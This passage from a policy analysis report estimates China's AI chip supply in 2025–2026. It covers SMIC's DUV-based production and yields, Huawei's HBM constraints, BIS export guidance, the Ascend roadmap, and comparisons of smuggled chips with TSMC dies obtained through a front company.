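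Informants are the only method here that should work about equally well against smuggling and proxy fabrication. Someone at Sophgo must have arranged for the dies to reach Huawei, much as someone in Bangkok must have arranged for the unmarked boxes. But the people who knew about Sophgo were probably fewer and mostly in China, where American prosecutors can't arrest them or offer them a deal.

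## SMIC: making Huawei's chips inside China

Huawei has probably used up most of its TSMC dies, so it now depends on SMIC, China's largest foundry, for new ones. SMIC can make Ascend dies in large numbers, although many are defective, and Huawei has more trouble getting memory for the dies than getting the dies themselves.

### Printing fine lines with older machines

Foundries use light to print circuits onto wafers, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has barred their sale to China since 2019. SMIC has to use the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

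In one exposure, such a machine can print lines no closer together than about:

193 ÷ (2 × 1.35) ≈ 71 nanometres

The numerical aperture, 1.35, measures how much light the lens gathers. The finest wires in N+3, SMIC's newest process in mass production, are 32.5 nanometres apart, according to *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026). SMIC makes them by multi-patterning, which builds up a single layer through several rounds of exposure, deposition and etching. Doubling the number of lines that one exposure can print halves the spacing to about 36 nanometres. That is still too wide, so the finest layers need three or four times as many lines as one exposure can print.

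According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four times the usual exposures. AEI estimates that a Chinese factory uses one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra exposure also adds a chance of misalignment or contamination.

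Patel and colleagues attribute SMIC's poor yields to its inexperience, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. Multi-patterning doesn't necessarily cause poor yields, since TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also relied on it.

N+3 packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei. That is about a quarter more than TSMC's 7-nanometre process, but half as many as the 3-nanometre TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by only 20%. The 32.5-nanometre measurement comes from SemiAnalysis's teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. SemiAnalysis attributed the chip to SMIC, which weakens the rumour that third parties were secretly getting Huawei's newest processors from TSMC. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and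 ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the chip is still well behind its foreign rivals in efficiency.

### Yield and cost

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. With D defects per square millimetre, dies with an area of A square millimetres have a yield of roughly e^(−D×A).

Epoch AI assumes that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. The same defect rate gives these results for larger dies:

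| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | about 143 | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910B or 910C | 665 mm² | about 80 | 18% | about 14 |

The bottom row is close to the 16 working dies out of 80 that a source reported to CSIS, so the assumption seems realistic. Slightly more dies are usable than the table shows, because a chip designer can switch off a few broken units and sell the die as a slower product.

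Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably changed its design to improve yield. The 910C and the new Ascend 950 both use two dies, but each die in the 950 is 40% smaller. As the table shows, a wafer that would yield seven working pairs of 910C dies yields about 25 pairs for the 950, or roughly twice as much working silicon by area.

AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC would get a 60% yield on the same die, each working SMIC die at a 20% yield would cost more than four times as much as TSMC's.

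Huawei can probably absorb the higher cost of SMIC's dies. TSMC's dies cost it about $170 each, and Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the best version of the 950. Even a die that cost ten times as much as TSMC's would be less than a tenth of the price of the finished chip. The bigger problem with low yields is that they use up wafers.

### Whether SMIC has enough wafers

AEI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion DUV machines in 2024 alone, and that China's fleet can almost certainly print the 1.6 million dies Huawei wants in 2026. At 16 working dies per wafer, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers, or about 8,300 a month. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC will be able to make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, a figure they call conservative. Huawei would need about 14% of that capacity, or less than 5% with the smaller dies of the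 950.

Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see SMIC as a much tighter limit, and call its capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Both views can be right, because Huawei is SMIC's favoured customer and can get its 14%, while smaller designers such as Sophgo compete for the capacity left after phone processors.

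Competition for SMIC's capacity may also be increasing. In 2025 Patel and colleagues pointed out that Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi could still order processors from TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. The BIS rule of November 2026 has largely ended those orders. Some of the phone makers may turn to SMIC, though others will buy processors from foreign designers.

### Eight stacks of memory per chip

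An Ascend 910C needs two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei bought most of its stacks abroad before the United States restricted them.

BIS announced the restriction on 2 December 2024. Selling advanced HBM to China, or to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere, now requires a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the restriction covers all HBM newer than HBM2, a type introduced in 2016. Sellers can still supply HBM2, but only directly to the end user and not for AI chips. The rule applies to South Korean memory because Samsung and SK Hynix use American machines.

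Suppliers had until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million memory stacks that month and 11.4 million in all, and that other sources brought the total to 13 million. They say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. The new restriction didn't yet apply, but a seller that knew Huawei was the real buyer would already have needed a licence under the 2020 Huawei rule.

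Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates how much of that was left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It used four stacks in each of about 300,000 910Bs and eight in each of about 610,000 910Cs, or 6.1 million in working chips. A fifth of packages fail and take their memory with them, which raises the total to 7.6 million.
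3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would go into 350,000 packages, of which about 280,000 would work.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish the stockpile this year. Its central estimate for Huawei's output in 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, which depend on four sources of memory:

- 750,000 of the cheaper 950PR, which probably uses slower memory similar to that in phones
- 430,000 910Cs, using the old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025
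- 240,000 of the more capable 950DT, using Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs using newly smuggled HBM

Estimates of how much controlled memory has been smuggled into China are speculative. Epoch AI based its estimate on unexplained jumps in distributors' revenue, which could have other causes. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that some of the memory had arrived inside chip packages, mounted beside processors that didn't work. It believed this trade had stopped after it became public, but that other sources might remain.

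The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be too high. The main Chinese supplier is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory. As of November 2026, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year. Only 20–30% of its output works, against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3. Chinese chipmakers are paying several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels. Huawei and three competitors have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%.

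CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly. Its gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026 because ordinary memory is scarce worldwide. It would probably earn less from any wafer it moved to a product that mostly fails, although the government may insist that it do so.

### Whether more dies from abroad would help

If a new front company got Huawei another million Ascend 910 dies, they would be enough for 500,000 910Cs, which would need 4 million stacks of HBM, not counting packaging losses. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Huawei would have to store most of the new dies. It already had a surplus of dies, and in 2025 SMIC was on course to make more than Huawei had memory for.

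China's negotiators seem to agree. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks, the negotiators asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

There are two exceptions. The 950PR appears to use memory that China can make in quantity, so extra dies for that chip could become finished products. Dies from a better process would also help, because they do more computing with each gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from about 3 times to 9 times. Another order like Sophgo's would therefore add little today, but a secret order on TSMC's 3-nanometre process could be very valuable in 2028.

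### The guidance of May 2025

A chip that a Chinese company designs and another Chinese company makes, for a customer in China, can still violate US law. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says that this is probably true of every Chinese chip above the 3A090 limits, whether the factory is in China or abroad. For an Ascend die from SMIC, the reasoning goes like this:

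1. Huawei's engineers send the design file to SMIC. If they drew it with American software, handing it over inside China is a transfer that needs a licence.
2. SMIC makes the dies with equipment that derives from US technology and delivers them to Huawei. That is a second transfer that needs a licence.
3. Huawei is on the Entity List and takes part in the transaction, which is a separate reason for needing a licence.

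BIS claims only a "high probability" that a licence was needed. The 950 is newer than the Ascends that the guidance names, but the same presumption covers it. It performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of 8,000, over the 4,800 limit. Even if Huawei used Chinese design software, US law would still cover the dies if any essential machine on SMIC's production line was based on US technology. SMIC is testing a Chinese-made immersion lithography machine, according to AEI, but lithography is only one of many steps in making a chip.

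The guidance is aimed mainly at people who use the chips. General Prohibition Ten forbids dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation, and *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that reading the guidance gives a person that knowledge. Anyone who has read it is aware of a high probability that an Ascend chip is unlawful. BIS used the same method in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of US controls, so that nobody could service them unknowingly.

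A buyer is supposed to ask its supplier whether BIS authorised both the transfer of the design and the delivery of the chip, but the supplier will almost never have such an authorisation. Crowell & Moring notes that BIS's usual licence exceptions don't help. BIS promises only that it won't pursue anyone who gets a chip purely to test or dismantle it, and this promise protects firms such as TechInsights.

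The scope of the prohibition is less certain. BIS officials have told industry groups that a company may breach it by supplying a part for a server that contains an Ascend, or by updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum, who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, says the legal basis for this is unclear, because a company that sells a server part isn't using or servicing the chip. He suggests that BIS publish its reasoning.

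### Enforcement against suppliers and foreign users

The United States can do little to SMIC or Huawei directly, since BIS can't search their factories. CSIS writes that US officials don't expect Chinese firms in China to comply with the rules, and that the rules work by changing how American and allied companies behave, because those companies have something to lose by breaking them.

Equipment suppliers are the main target. Applied Materials, for example, paid its $253 million fine over machines for SMIC. In December 2024 BIS also claimed jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment. It exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

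The December rule covers only the better immersion machines, and AEI says Chinese factories have adapted older ones for 7-nanometre work. Patel and colleagues say allies tend to follow American controls months later or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment. AEI wants controls based on what a machine can do rather than on who is buying it or for what. It also wants to stop ASML from servicing the immersion machines already in China, which need specialised maintenance about every six months. Ending that service would hurt SMIC sooner than a ban on new sales, but AEI concedes that it would cause serious friction with the Dutch government and probably lead China to retaliate.

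The May guidance instead targets Huawei's customers. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has been exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt. A Malaysian data centre that also wants Nvidia chips has good reason to refuse Huawei's Ascend chips, but the guidance is less of a deterrent inside China. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

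### Huawei's roadmap

On 17 September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* gives the new specifications, shown here beside those of the 950 series. Speed is in thousands of trillions of 4-bit operations a second:

| Chip | Planned date | Speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
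| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |

The Ascend 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Huawei has admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand in China.

Shortly before this update, Epoch AI predicted that Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips would stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and raise that share to only about 11%.

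Epoch AI projected that Nvidia's best chip would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, which matches a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin, at 35,000 trillion operations a second, with the 950. With the 960DT in the update, Rubin would be about 9 times as fast. But the 960DT only equals the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, so the lag is still more than four years.

Huawei could meet its new launch date and still ship very few chips, because the schedule change does not solve its memory problem. A 960DT carries twice as much memory as a 950DT. If it uses eight stacks, as the 910C does, each must deliver 1.2 terabytes a second. That is HBM3E speed, and CXMT's version reportedly falls short of it.

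### The case for a faster catch-up

Epoch AI could be too pessimistic if Chinese memory improves quickly. CXMT may begin mass production of HBM3E in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, and its planned factories could raise its capacity from about 300,000 wafers a month to more than 600,000. Huawei is also designing its own HBM. It will present a paper in San Francisco in February 2027 on a version with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4, according to World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠*. However, the design bonds five wafers directly together, which requires very precise alignment, and presenting a paper doesn't show what yield Huawei can achieve.

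Huawei can also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It says its systems will soon link as many as 100,000 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's racks. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but warns that data moves much more slowly between distant chips, so performance depends heavily on software. Huawei's software is still immature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, failed, and went back to Nvidia. But Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to fix the problems.

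The third possibility is to stack two layers of logic, which adds transistors without finer lines. Huawei calls this LogicFolding and reports a 54% gain in density on a phone processor. US controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding the layers. But a stack fails if either layer is defective, and at Epoch AI's assumed defect rate, only about 1% of stacks made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030.

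Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but Nvidia supplies the whole world, while Huawei's customers are mostly in China. Huawei's 2030 output would be at least half of what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026.

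## How much computing power each route supplied

Huawei's dies from TSMC amounted to roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Both estimates are rough, and the smuggling one could easily be off by a factor of two. To compare the two routes, analysts convert each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by an H100's.

### Converting the TSMC dies

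SemiAnalysis's count of 2.9 million dies converts like this:

1. An Ascend 910C takes two dies, so 2.9 million are enough for 1.45 million packages.
2. If 70% of the packages work, Huawei ends up with about 1.02 million chips.
3. Epoch AI puts the 910C at 780–800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An H100 does 989 trillion, so a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100.
4. The dies therefore come to about 810,000 H100-equivalents.

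CSIS's minimum of 2 million dies would make up to a million 910Cs. According to the CSIS figures in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, about three-quarters of these would survive packaging, together equivalent to 600,000 H100s.

The yield is uncertain too. Epoch AI's assumption of 80% is higher still, so 70% is on the cautious side. The possible totals, in H100-equivalents, are:

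| Dies | 70% yield | 75% yield | 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million (CSIS's minimum) | 560,000 | 600,000 | 640,000 |
| 2.9 million (SemiAnalysis) | 810,000 | 870,000 | 930,000 |

Huawei also put many of the dies into 910Bs, which use one each, but this hardly changes the result because the computing power per die is similar. A 910B is usually rated at 0.32 of an H100, while each die in a 910C contributes 0.4 of an H100, or about 0.3 after packaging losses.

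Peak speed probably overstates the Ascend's actual performance. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. At that rate, the 810,000 figure falls to about 610,000 and the CSIS figure to 450,000. But the 910C moves data to and from memory almost as fast as an H100, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip is running a finished model.

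These totals cover all the dies, regardless of when Huawei used them. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascends Huawei actually shipped were equivalent to 180,000 H100s in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, or 710,000 in total.

### Epoch AI's two estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined an estimate of the chips that left legitimate supply chains with an estimate of the chips on sale in China.

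For the first, Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nine-tenths of it. Epoch AI then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody has discovered. It ran simulations with thousands of random draws, but the middle values give a fair idea of how the calculation works:

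1. Between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China. Three-quarters of them is about 106,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Anything from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Half is about 55,000.
3. The smaller cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
4. Taking off a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000.
5. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times that, or about 610,000.

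Epoch AI's own median from this method is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. A rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000. Epoch AI puts the upper end of the rate at 80% in its main text but 60% in a note.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It widened the range of sellers for 2025, when there was less reporting. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. The Financial Times had reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Finally, Epoch AI added about a fifth for companies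 that smuggle chips for themselves without a reseller. The result is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two methods roughly agree, which makes their results more convincing, but they share some evidence. Five of the sellers and brokers appear in both lists, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may have come through the alleged Supermicro scheme.

The combined interval also looks too narrow. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, which pulls extreme results towards the middle, so the low end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than either method's low end. A more cautious reader might use 180,000 to 2.3 million, which covers the full range of both methods.

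Other estimates are similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gave a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000, and its resale method borrows heavily from the CNAS model. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called that data patchy and probably unreliable.

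In ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a single case, the Supermicro indictment, raised the model's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median for the same year is higher, at 480,000, mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200.

### The routes side by side

These are rough totals for the computing power that China had acquired by about the end of 2025:

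| Route | H100-equivalents | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Huawei Ascends, mostly with TSMC dies | 710,000 | no combined range | Epoch AI |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 200,000 | no separate range | ChinaTalk |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

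ChinaTalk counts the Ascends as "homegrown", along with chips from designers such as Alibaba and Cambricon, for a total of 904,000. That grouping is reasonable for counting who designed the chips but misleading about who can make them. If the Ascends with TSMC dies count as proxy fabrication, that route probably supplied more computing power than legal imports did. The Chinese-made remainder would be 200,000 plus however many Ascend dies came from SMIC.

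The legal total is low partly because the chips China could legally buy had less computing power. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s in computing power. This measure understates the H20's usefulness, because the chip has fast memory and is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Early in 2026 Erich Grunewald forecast where China would get its computing power that year. He expected about 60% from legal imports, 25% from domestic production, 10% from smuggling and under 5% from proxy fabrication.

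Epoch AI's work on Huawei gives a sense of the quantities involved. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make chips worth 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If that were the whole of the domestic 25%, China's total would be about 3.5 million, and the other shares would work out as follows:

- **Legal imports** would be about 2.1 million. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial's *TSMC, Korean Firms 'Can Send Chipmaking Tools to China Plants'*. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so Nvidia would have had to fill nearly all of those orders.
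- **Smuggling** would be about 350,000, less than Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. A fall would make sense if buyers could get H200s legally.
- **Proxy fabrication** would be under 175,000. Grunewald assumed a 10% chance of another case on the scale of TSMC's, and 10% of 810,000 is about 80,000, or 2% of the total.

The share for proxy fabrication is an average of two very different outcomes. Most likely there is no new case, and the share from new orders is zero. But another case like Sophgo's could add nearly a quarter to China's supply if Huawei could find the memory to use the dies.

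Grunewald also dated SemiAnalysis's projection for the TSMC stockpile a year too early. Patel and colleagues made it in September 2025 and expected the dies to last until about June 2026, so the old dies were still going into new chips during the year he was forecasting. If about 500,000 dies were left at the start of 2026, they would make Ascend chips equivalent to around 150,000 H100s, nearly twice the expected contribution of a new case. These chips count toward 2026 only if they are dated by when Huawei finished them rather than when TSMC made the dies.

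The forecast for legal imports has so far been far too high, mostly because of Beijing. Chinese customs officers received instructions to block H200s, and in April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had earned nothing from selling them to China, according to the newsletter AI Central. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*).

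At $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters reported, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. Even if Nvidia had sold the same number in the previous quarter, the total would be less than a tenth of what the forecast implied. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large Chinese internet companies have received about 10,000 each, which is consistent with a total of that size. It also reports that about 600,000 more are held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

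US export conditions might have limited sales anyway. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists a rule that shipments to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive. If BIS counts each model separately, Nvidia would have had to sell 4 million H200s at home to sell 2 million to China, and American customers have moved on to newer chips.

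On these figures, with smuggling at the level Grunewald expected, domestic production would supply about two-thirds of China's new computing power in 2026 and legal H200s about 7%. The legal share would rise to about a third if China let in the 600,000 chips from Hong Kong. It could also rise if Nvidia delivered the more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered. The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules. A card that needs no licence can have at most about 0.3 of an H100's performance, so the order would add at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents. That would still be a large addition, but the reports are of orders, not deliveries.

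### One order against hundreds of deals

One of the larger smuggling deals on record was a broker's sale of 2,400 H100s to a Chinese appliance company for $120 million. It would take about 340 deals of that size to match the 810,000 H100-equivalents in Huawei's TSMC dies. Most deals are much smaller. One seller told the New York Times that customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and it would take 2,700 orders of 300 chips to reach the same total. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced were worth about $270,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. The alleged Supermicro scheme is by far the largest, and it would take about six schemes of that size to match Huawei's TSMC dies.

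Proxy fabrication scales so well because once TSMC had accepted Sophgo as a customer and approved the design, each further batch of wafers was a routine repeat order. Smugglers have to compete with many lawful customers for chips that have already been made. Large orders also attract attention, and the broker's 2,400 chips were enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff to check that they were properly installed.

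Huawei's 2.9 million dies were also cheap, at about $500 million in total, or around $600 per H100-equivalent. Adding the memory a finished chip needs, at Epoch AI's price of $15 a gigabyte, raises that to about $4,000 after packaging losses. The Supermicro servers cost nearly $18,000 per H100-equivalent before any smugglers' markup. That price includes other server parts, but much of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin, which Huawei doesn't pay.

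One discovery can end a supply that depends on a single large order. TSMC stopped the whole supply within days of learning where the dies had gone. Buyers of smuggled chips can turn to dozens of other dealers if one in Shenzhen runs out.

### Why smugglers still get better chips

Smugglers can obtain any chip Nvidia is selling at the time. By Epoch AI's figures, the average chip smuggled into China in 2025 had the computing power of 1.7 H100s, about twice that of a 910C. A B200 has the power of about 2.5 H100s, or roughly three 910Cs. It also comes with its memory attached, whereas Huawei had to obtain eight memory stacks for every pair of dies.

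A front company can only obtain chips that the hidden customer can design. Huawei might get better chips from a newer process, and SemiAnalysis believes Huawei has had a 5-nanometre data-centre processor made at TSMC. But an order for a large AI die on TSMC's best process would be conspicuous, because few companies have a reason to place one.

Nvidia's software is the other big advantage of smuggled chips. Of the 22 notable AI models CNAS counted that were built solely by Chinese developers and had publicly known training hardware, only two were trained on Chinese chips. But Nvidia won't repair smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk thinks it's unclear how well they work in very large groups.

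Buyers seem willing to accept that. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times as much as a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, about four times the licensed price, though the figure includes the server's other parts.
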